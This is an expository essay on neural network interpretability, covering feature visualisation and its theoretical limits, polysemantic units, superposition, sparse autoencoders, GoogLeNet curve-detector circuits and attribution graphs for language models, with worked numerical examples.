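The proof doesn't rule out predicting a straight-line function of one input, because two points determine a line. Limiting a function's steepness can also make two points enough. If a function goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, it has to be the straight line between them. If slopes of up to 2 are allowed, both functions from the proof qualify, so the two points no longer determine the function.

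Even when a unit computes a weighted sum, which is about the simplest function of several pixels, a visualisation correctly shows which pixels should be bright or dark for a high output, but not which pixels matter more. For example, one unit might compute 0.9p + 0.1(1 − q) and another 0.1p + 0.9(1 − q), where p and q are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Both outputs are highest when the first pixel is white and the second black, and lowest when the colours are reversed, so the two units have the same visualisations. But when both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

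Searching only among images of a fixed length, as Erhan and colleagues did, would solve this for weighted sums. If pixel values may be negative, the best image would show that p counts nine times as much as q in the first function. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a constraint could make the pictures reliable for weighted sums, but deep units are not weighted sums of pixels.

### What the theorem leaves open

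The theorem sets a very high standard because it uses the largest error across every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static. Someone could predict a unit's response to nearly every photograph and still fail to meet it.

Geirhos and colleagues note that they could also extend their theorem to dataset examples, because two functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and differ at nearby points. Read this way, the theorem is mostly a reminder that a few observations of an unknown function don't determine the rest of it. People who predict a unit's behaviour from photographs also need an assumption, usually that similar images produce similar activations.

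The theorem shows that a misleading counterpart exists for almost any unit, but not that training would ever produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether it would, though they stress that their counterexamples are simple functions of the sort a network could easily learn. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the 2020 experiment in which people predicted activations better than chance, because people's natural reading of the pictures may happen to work for the units tested. But a viewer has no known way to tell in advance which units it works for.

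If simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes, units that behave more like straight lines should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which they already had results from tests with people. They started the search from photographs that strongly activate each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search were easier for people to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the correlation weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure of straightness showed no relationship. They call the evidence preliminary.

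One way around the theorem is to show more than the extremes, as Zhou and colleagues do with q, their reweighted version of the distribution of natural images, p. Rearranging their formula gives the activation s of an image X:

s(X) = (log(q(X)/p(X)) + log Z) / β.

Anyone who knew p and q exactly could therefore work out the difference in activation between any two natural images, up to the scale factor β. In the earlier example with β = 1, the logarithm of q/p is about −0.75 for images without a dog, 1.25 for distant dogs and 3.25 for close-ups of fur. These values are 2 apart, as are the activations of 0, 2 and 4. In practice a viewer sees only a few samples from q and can't do this calculation, but the samples include images that activate the feature moderately.

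### Exploring and confirming

*Feature Visualization* described pictures as one building block among several and compared them with dataset examples. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* added activations and attribution, and called the resulting interfaces "speculative". The theorem is about what the extremes alone can guarantee, so it is a weak objection to an approach that also uses other evidence. The similarity test is a stronger objection to the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations", because the causes it finds for class units in GoogLeNet may not be the ones that activate them in photographs.

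In the poster for their 2024 conference presentation, Geirhos and colleagues still advise using the pictures to explore and generate hypotheses, but confirming those hypotheses by other means. Psychologists draw the same distinction between exploratory and confirmatory work. A researcher may analyse data in twenty ways to look for something interesting, but can't then present the most striking result as if it were the only test.

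An undated essay published by Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that feature visualisation is exploratory in this sense. The search adjusts pixels to raise an activation, and researchers keep the penalties and transformations that make the pictures easier to understand. Understandable pictures are therefore poor evidence that the network's units are understandable. The essay also objects to removing high-frequency patterns on the assumption, which nobody has conclusively shown to be true, that they play no part in classifying real photographs.

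This criticism seems right about the general claim that networks consist of understandable parts. It is less damaging to a guess about one unit, because a researcher can test that guess without the picture. For example, photographs broadly supported the guess that unit 143 in mixed4a detects fur. In a stricter test, the researcher would use new photographs from the whole range of activations and write down predictions before looking, for instance that a fur coat activates the unit and a hairless dog doesn't. If the hairless dog activated the unit just as strongly, the guess would be wrong, however convincing the picture looked. Changing the input, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball, or reading the weights that lead into the unit can further support the guess.

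Geirhos and colleagues show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. They therefore advise auditors not to rely on such pictures for a model that someone else trained. They also recommend showing dataset examples next to the pictures, but caution that someone could manipulate the examples too.

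## Does one unit stand for one thing?

Unit 55 in the GoogLeNet layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars. When *Feature Visualization* drew it with the diversity term, some pictures showed animal faces and others car bodies. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. This limits attribution by channel, because the unit's contribution to the output doesn't show whether the network used it as a cat detector or a car detector.

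*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described a hidden unit whose picture combined a yellow dog with a bathtub, wherever the search started. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) found no earlier mention of polysemantic units in the machine learning literature.

The things that excite such a unit may be related after all. A cat's face and the front of a car both have two round shapes side by side, and perhaps the unit detects that. Carter and colleagues suspected something similar of the detector that seemed to confuse a baseball's red stitching with a shark's mouth. Calling a unit polysemantic therefore requires a person to judge that no single property connects the things that excite it. That judgement is easier to accept for some units in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron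 that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to web servers.

### Are single units special?

Perhaps the network represents features along directions instead, where a direction is a fixed weighted combination of a layer's units. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the others. One can then ask whether the directions of single units are more meaningful than other directions.

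Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that one unit doesn't stand for one thing. They found the held-out images that activated a given unit most and looked for something the images had in common, then did the same for random directions in activation space. The images for random directions looked as coherent as those for units, both for handwritten digits and for photographs in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. But the researchers judged this by eye from a handful of images per direction, and some of their descriptions are easy to satisfy. For example, they describe one unit as detecting an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke".

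Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled regions with 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. For each unit, Network Dissection finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the region M above that threshold. If L is the region labelled with some concept, the unit's score for the concept is

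IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where the sums run over the images. The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator counts those that lie in at least one.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The score is 400 / 3,600, or about 0.11. A unit counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and it is named after its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each would pass with 77 pixels in common. The researchers report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

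Network Dissection tested whether single units match concepts better than random combinations of units do. It took an AlexNet trained to recognise places and replaced the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them, all perpendicular to one another. This rotates the layer's axes but loses no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. After the top layers were retrained on the rotated version, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

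This is fairly strong evidence that single units are special in that network, and suggests why the 2013 comparison missed it. The top images for some rotated directions, such as one that seemed to detect heads, looked as consistent as those for a real unit, but these directions overlapped less with the labels across the whole collection. *Feature Visualization* reached an intermediate conclusion, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. It too relied on informal inspection, and the random directions it displayed were hand-picked.

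A likely reason for the difference is that the network applies max(0, ·) to each unit separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this singles out the units' directions and encourages features to line up with them. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, have no such step, so there is no reason to expect any one number in the list to mean something.

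A high score from Network Dissection doesn't show that a unit has only one meaning. The method gives each unit only its best-matching label, so one that responds to cats and cars could be labelled a cat detector. In a GoogLeNet trained on places, the researchers themselves point out a unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. A unit can also score badly because it detects something missing from the list of concepts.

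Network Dissection also ranks networks differently from the automated score that Zimmermann and colleagues later used, which put GoogLeNet first. Network Dissection detects the most distinct concepts in ResNet, and fewer in GoogLeNet than in any other network tested except AlexNet. The two results needn't conflict, because the later score is an average over units, while Network Dissection counts the concepts in a whole layer, which favours wide layers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found many more concepts when they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

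### Three features in two units

If features tend to line up with units, it is puzzling that unit 55 responds to both cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues offer an explanation called superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap. Their toy network compresses a list of features, x, into a smaller number of units, h, and then tries to recover the list:

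h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>h + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. ReLU is max(0, ·), W<sup>T</sup> is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of added constants. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible, with more weight on important features.

Suppose there are three features but only two units, and b is zero. The features can point in three evenly spaced directions, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees:

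| Active feature | Direction | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature 2 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 300° | 0.5 | −0.87 |

The first unit has an activation of 0.5 for both feature 1 and feature 3, so it is polysemantic. Anyone studying it alone would find that two unrelated features activate it equally, although the layer as a whole distinguishes them.

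To read a feature back, the network multiplies each unit's activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction and adds the products. When only feature 1 is active, the readings are 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, so the network recovers the list exactly. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the units hold −0.5 and 0.87, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come back at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

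The triangle is better than giving features 1 and 2 a unit each and dropping feature 3 if features coincide rarely enough. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, always at strength 1. Dropping feature 3 gives an average squared error of p, because the network misses that feature whenever it occurs. The triangle's error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. When features are active 5% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. When they are active half the time, the triangle's error is about 0.56, compared with 0.50, so dropping a feature is better.

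The trained toy networks follow the same pattern. Given five features of unequal importance and two units, a network whose features are nearly always active stores only the two most important. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon. Without the ReLU, superposition doesn't reduce the overall error at any level of sparsity, because negative readings then count as errors too.

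Real layers have far more room for features than the toy networks do. A layer with n units can have only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The toy networks also tended to give features that occur together perpendicular directions, and to let features interfere if they rarely occur together. This may partly explain why one unit's meanings seem so unrelated, since a cat and a car seldom appear at the same place in a photograph.

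Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear" how far their results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic units don't prove superposition, a distinction made in the title of the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. For example, two features at 45 and 135 degrees are perpendicular, so they fit into two units without overlap, but the second unit still responds to both.

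Training can favour polysemantic units even where superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues imagine a language model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

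Their experiments were consistent with this. They trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. They stopped trying to build networks without polysemantic neurons and instead decomposed the activations of a network after training.

### Finding the directions

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* admitted that its researchers had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Superposition suggests a way to choose them. A network benefits from superposition only if features are rarely active, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that one can look for a set of directions that reproduces each activation vector using only a few directions at a time. Mathematicians had already studied this problem as sparse dictionary learning.

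A sparse autoencoder approximates a solution. It takes in a layer's activation vector x and computes an activation f<sub>i</sub> for each entry i in a long list of features:

f<sub>i</sub> = ReLU( W<sub>e</sub>(x − b<sub>d</sub>) + b<sub>e</sub> )<sub>i</sub>.

It then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions d<sub>i</sub>, each of length 1:

x̂ = b<sub>d</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>.

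Training sets the weights W<sub>e</sub>, the directions and the constants b<sub>d</sub> and b<sub>e</sub> so as to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how heavily. Nobody specifies what the features are, and the loss doesn't measure whether a person can understand them.

The triangle shows why the second term is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so raising all three feature activations by the same amount leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. When only feature 1 is active, the lists (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all reproduce the vector exactly. Their activations add up to 1, 4 and 7, so the penalty is lowest for (1, 0, 0), the correct answer.

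Slower methods search for the best list of activations separately for each vector, and they can succeed where a single weighted sum and a ReLU fail. For example, they could recover features 1 and 2 at full strength when both are active. Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker method partly because the later layers of a network also work with weighted sums and simple switches, so a stronger method might find features that the network itself cannot use.

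They tried it on a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons of the kind described here. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Some features stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match vectors that the autoencoder reproduced badly. They argue that the typical feature in the 4,096-feature autoencoder is interpretable, and that some features have specific effects on the output that no single neuron has.

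In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. A summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, lists three autoencoders for the middle of the network, with 1, 4 and 34 million features. According to the reading notes *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, fewer than 300 features were active on average for each token (a word or part of a word), which is fewer than one in 100,000 for the largest autoencoder. The notes also record that features carried over between languages and between text and images, and that larger autoencoders had a larger share of features that never activated. In a blog post on the day of publication, Willison (2024) highlighted features for sycophantic praise and for sarcastic praise.

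These results made it plausible that the method would work on a large model. They also let researchers connect features, rather than polysemantic neurons, into circuits. But a list of millions of features with convincing examples can still be wrong in ways the examples don't reveal.

### Faults in the list

Several faults follow from the loss function, and researchers have since observed them in practice. The simplest is reconstruction error. Suppose a feature's true activation is 1 and no other feature is active. The autoencoder then chooses the activation f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, f is 0.9 instead of 1. A smaller λ reduces this shrinkage but lets more features become active, which makes the result harder to interpret. The list of features also omits anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and a small error in the activations may have a large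 effect on the network's output. Researchers can measure this effect by putting the reconstructed activations back into the network and checking how much worse it performs.

A feature can also absorb part of another. Suppose a network has one direction for animals and a perpendicular one for dogs, and both are active at strength 1 whenever the input shows a dog. An autoencoder that learns these two directions reproduces their sum at a penalty of 2λ. If it instead learns a "dog" direction halfway between them, it can reproduce the same sum with a single activation of about 1.41, leaving the "animal" feature at zero. The penalty falls to about 1.41λ, so the loss favours an "animal" feature that responds to every animal except dogs. Its top examples would show cats, horses and birds, so a researcher would reasonably label it "animal", but anyone who used it to detect animals would miss every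 dog.

Features also split as the list grows. A short list may have one feature for dogs where a longer one has separate features for beagles and Labradors. Bricken and colleagues report this kind of splitting in their language model. They fitted lists of very different lengths to the same 512 neurons, so the number of features depends partly on the length the researcher chooses. The 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet are therefore not a count of its concepts.

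Two training runs don't always give the same list of features, because training starts from random weights and different sets of directions can achieve a similar loss. However, Bricken and colleagues report similar features in different models, which they take as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. Both findings can be true if common features reappear in most runs and rarer ones don't. In that case, a feature found in a single run is weaker evidence about the network than one found in several.

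These problems would be easier to solve if researchers agreed on what the correct list is. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, but they concede that this is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description. They also looked for a number that would show whether an autoencoder is working, like an ordinary classifier's error on new data, but found nothing satisfactory. A low loss doesn't show that the list is correct, since the faulty "animal" list has a lower loss than the correct one.

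The approach assumes that each feature is a single direction, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* questions. If a network represents something in another way, an autoencoder may break it into pieces that each look like a feature. The evidence is mixed. Bricken and colleagues recount one apparent counterexample that other researchers resolved by finding a different description of the same network, in which the features were directions.

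### Drawing the learned directions

Feature visualisation can draw any direction whose activation has a gradient, so it works on an autoencoder's features as well as on units. The search maximises f<sub>i</sub> instead of a channel's activation. Gorton (2024) applied this method to GoogLeNet, the same network as unit 55, where the limits of drawing units one at a time were apparent.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) compares raw channels with autoencoder features in one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures of raw channels were mostly unclear. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its dataset examples showed dogs, cats and bears. The autoencoder's features gave more consistent pictures, including human figures, roses and cables. The best example of where an optimised picture should help is a feature whose pictures always showed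 strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its dataset examples had no object or texture in common, so someone looking only at them could easily have missed their shared diagonal composition.

The comparison is imperfect. The researchers judged the pictures by eye, tuned the settings separately for channels and features, and reported the better of two noise settings for each. The method also relies on a starting image that the model generates with the target channel or feature turned up. The results for both channels and features were noise without this image, and turning up a feature that already has a clear meaning will tend to produce a clearer one.

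Extreme activations also remain a problem. The picture of the diagonal feature reached an activation of 10.6, whereas the highest value observed in normal operation was between 3 and 4. An autoencoder can separate meanings that share a unit, but it doesn't stop the search from finding images unlike anything the network normally processes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues designed their diffusion-based sampling for sparse features with this problem in mind. They add that images are harder to work with than text, because text comes in separate tokens that can anchor an interpretation.

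It also isn't settled whether the learned features in image networks are easier to understand than the units. Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic advantage, but their test used photographs with extreme activations. It may have missed an advantage at ordinary activation levels, where a polysemantic unit's weaker meanings would be more likely to show up.

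## How do features combine into a computation, and can the account be checked?

The weights show how a network calculates one feature from others, which even an accurate list of features leaves out. If one unit detects wheels and a later unit detects cars, a large positive weight between them means a wheel counts as evidence for a car. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed explaining networks in terms of "circuits", each a set of features and the weights between them. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features.

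*Zoom In* makes three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that they correspond to directions people can understand. The second is that weights join features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues present all three as speculative and compare them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but his claim about how cells form was badly wrong.

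"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that experiments should be able to prove an interpretability explanation wrong. A test with users can show that a method is helpful without showing that its explanations are true. Researchers can test an explanation of a small circuit by using it to predict what will happen when they edit the weights, then making the edit.

### A car detector and its weights

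One unit in the GoogLeNet layer mixed4c detects cars. Olah and colleagues traced its weights back to detectors for windows and wheels. GoogLeNet is convolutional, so the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. These grids show that windows excite the car detector near the top of its field of view, and wheels excite it near the bottom.

With invented weights, the calculation might look like this:

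a = max(0, 2·windows<sub>top</sub> − windows<sub>bottom</sub> + 2·wheels<sub>bottom</sub> − wheels<sub>top</sub>).

If an upright car produces activations of 3 for windows at the top and 3 for wheels at the bottom, the car detector's activation is 12. For the same car upside down, the weighted sum is −6 and the activation is 0. Someone who had read only the weights could therefore predict that an upside-down car won't activate the unit, then test this by turning a photograph over. A picture of the input that activates the unit most might also show an upright car, but not how much the orientation matters.

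The weights are readable only because the units they connect have labels. Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compare an unlabelled network to a computer program whose variables have lost their names. His team uses feature visualisations to supply the missing names. The published weight grids are slightly simplified. In many places GoogLeNet reduces a layer to a few channels before combining neighbouring positions. The researchers multiply the weights from these two steps together, which ignores the max(0, ·) between them.

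In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly detect dogs, instead of having a dedicated car detector. Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units aren't just a failure to separate cars from dogs, because the network had already separated them one layer earlier. They explain the mixing by superposition, which frees units for other features. Superposition also makes circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

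Another circuit in GoogLeNet detects dogs' heads. Over several layers, one pathway detects heads that face left and another detects heads that face right. Each inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. The researchers were surprised to find anything this orderly, because the network could have just looked for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also tested the explanation by removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck, and Olah reports that the network then misclassified animals facing right.

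### Ten units that respond to curves

The team's most thorough check, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examined ten units in the earlier layer mixed3b. Each unit responds to curves in a different orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. The researchers chose curves because they are easy to draw and are only a modest step from edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect. The work took months, though they had expected it to take a week.

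*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves:

| Evidence | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimised images for each unit, with and without a diversity term | Curves every time |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs from the whole range of activations | Clear curves at the top, flatter or tilted ones lower down |
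| Synthetic images | Drew curves of chosen orientation, radius and colour | A strong response only near the unit's own orientation |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that activate a unit | As one unit's response fades, the next unit's rises |
| Implementation | Read the weights that lead into the units | Positive weights laid out along a curve |
| Use | Read the weights that lead out of the units | Connections to detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
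| Handwritten weights | Built curve detectors by hand from the explanation | Responses close to those of the originals |

These kinds of evidence catch different mistakes. For example, many of the photographs that most excite unit 379 show clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs might call it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed and visualised the result, which showed that unit 379 was responding to the curves in the photographs. The usual doubts about attribution don't apply here, because the input to a unit, before the max(0, ·), is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations.

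They also examined weaker responses, for which optimised pictures and top photographs are least informative. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated unit 379. His labels matched the activations well. But the unit responds in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images he would call curves produce a weak response or none, because strong responses are so rare.

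The researchers weighted each activation level by its contribution to the unit's average output to see which images matter most to the rest of the network. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%, less than one might expect from a "curve detector". The researchers attribute much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata missed, and the attribution pictures show curves in many of those images. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the researchers' own reading of the pictures.

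The drawn curves produced some of the strongest responses, up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on photographs. They also exposed a weakness, since changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. The units responded more weakly to drawn corners than to curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners off. The units also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers offer several explanations but don't favour any.

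### Writing the weights by hand

According to the explanation, GoogLeNet builds its curve detectors in stages. Early layers detect edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and small curves, and mixed3b combines those into larger curves. At each point along the curve, a detector has positive weights from earlier detectors that match the curve's direction there, and negative weights from earlier detectors that match the opposite orientation.

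If this is right, it should be possible to make curve detectors by following the recipe, without copying the trained weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. When they showed drawn curves to the handmade and trained networks, the handmade units responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colour and texture less well. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, Nanda adds that putting the handmade units into GoogLeNet mostly restored its original performance, but he gives no figure.

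This is stronger evidence than a picture because the explanation has to produce the right response to weak and moderate inputs as well as to the best one. Someone who mistook the √x unit from the example by Geirhos and colleagues for the x² unit could produce a perfect picture of it. But if they built their version and ran it at x = 0.5, it would output 0.25 instead of about 0.71.

Handwritten weights don't fully confirm the account. Even if the handwritten units match the trained units' responses to drawn curves, the trained units might also respond to a rare second kind of photograph. Two networks can also produce similar responses by different methods. The evidence from the trained weights makes this less likely, but Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights into the curve detectors.

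The result covers very little of GoogLeNet. Nanda puts the curve circuit at around 50,000 weights, less than 1% of the network's 6.8 million. The circuit is also unusually easy to explain, because it is close to the pixels and its ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of each other, so one explanation covers them all. Detectors for different dog breeds, such as Labradors and beagles, are not related in this way. In 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. This was the team's own judgement, and most of those neurons had not been tested nearly as thoroughly as the curve detectors. Olah also said that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

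### Do other networks learn the same circuits?

Months of work on ten units are easier to justify if the results apply to other networks, and curve detectors do appear elsewhere. Olah and colleagues show them in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, and report that some low-level features also form in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, also appear in several networks. They seem to help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Their recurrence is more interesting because the researchers hadn't expected such a feature and understood it only after studying the units.

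Even so, they call this evidence anecdotal. Two units in different networks can have highly correlated activations and still detect different things. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs. To show that a circuit is universal, researchers would have to match the features over several layers and then find similar weights between them in every network. Olah also mentions networks trained to play Atari games, which seem to learn few interpretable features.

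If universality is mostly true, researchers could catalogue features once, in what *Zoom In* describes as a kind of periodic table. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and start again whenever those models changed.

Later work showed that the catalogue was incomplete even for curves in GoogLeNet. The ten detectors leave gaps between some orientations, which Cammarata and colleagues attributed partly to other units that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found more curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. Several people had studied the family for months, and it was probably the best understood group of units in any network, but anyone examining one unit at a time would have missed these detectors, which lie along directions in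 activation space instead of in single units.

### From pixels to words

When researchers turned to language models, they had to give up optimised images. Nanda points out that an image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, which lets the search follow the gradient. Text is made of discrete tokens with no intermediate values between them, so the search can't follow a gradient in the same way.

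Suppose a model represented three words by the numbers 1, 4 and 9. If the search starts at 4 and the gradient points towards higher numbers, a small step might lead to 4.3, which doesn't represent a word, and rounding to the nearest word leads back to 4. A larger step could reach 9, but the gradient only describes what happens near 4, so the word at 9 might lower the activation. Real models represent each token by a long list of numbers, but the problem is the same.

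Researchers therefore went back to dataset examples. The "feature visualizations" in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) are text snippets highlighted to show how strongly a feature responded to each token, along with lists of the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The snippets come from the whole range of activations, from the strongest down to almost zero. This improves on the old pictures, which showed only the peak, but dataset examples again leave it unclear whether a feature responds to a thing or to whatever usually accompanies it.

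The number of features is another problem, since the largest set in *Circuit Tracing* has 30 million. Someone who spent one minute on each, without sleeping, would need 57 years. Language models can label features instead, by reading the snippets for each one and writing a short description. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from such labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also had language models score how interpretable the features were, using two measures. On both, larger sets scored better, and learned features scored much better than the model's own neurons. The scores help compare methods, but they don't establish that a particular label is right.

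A feature's label can be adequate for one prompt but wrong in general. One graph about Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The label makes sense there because the prompt doesn't mention synergy, but it would mislead anyone using the feature to find text about basketball players.

### Building an attribution graph

These language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token of the text. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the lists. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a logit for every possible next token.

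*Circuit Tracing* explains how a transformer chose one particular token. Its method first replaces the neurons in the MLPs with features. A sparse autoencoder can't do this well, because it only reproduces the activations it receives. A transcoder takes in what an MLP receives and predicts what the MLP will output, so its features can take over the MLP's job. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature in one layer can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones:

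ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> D<sub>k→ℓ</sub> a<sub>k</sub>.

Here a<sub>k</sub> contains the feature activations in layer k, D<sub>k→ℓ</sub> contains the weights that turn them into a contribution to layer ℓ, and ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. As with sparse autoencoders, training reduces the prediction error while penalising feature activity. In a small 18-layer model, an average of about 88 of the 10 million features are active per token.

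With the features in place of the MLPs, the small model chose the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy cases. Outside Anthropic, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a similar figure of 59% of tokens correct, with about 79 active features.

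Half is not enough to explain every prompt, so the researchers build a corrected version for the prompt they want to study. They record the features' error in every layer and add it back as a fixed amount. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the others. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right. The corrections make up for whatever the features miss, so even useless features would give an exact match.

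The graph can then show where each activation came from. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error corrections and the possible outputs. The connection from a source s to a target t has the strength

A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> · w<sub>s→t</sub>,

where a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of the source and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the rate at which the target's input rises with it. This is the product of activation and gradient from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. In 2018 the product was only an estimate when several layers lay between source and target. Here it is exact for direct connections, because the researchers have frozen or replaced everything in between that isn't linear.

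For example, the small model completes the sentence "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for discussions of basketball has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the "basketball" output, so it contributes 2. A "say a sport" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and the error corrections contribute 0.3. These add up to a logit of 3.5. One can trace the basketball feature back to its own sources in the same way, and continue back to the words of the prompt.

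In the real graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour the names of sports, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball. To test this, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" had a large effect on the basketball logit but much less on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

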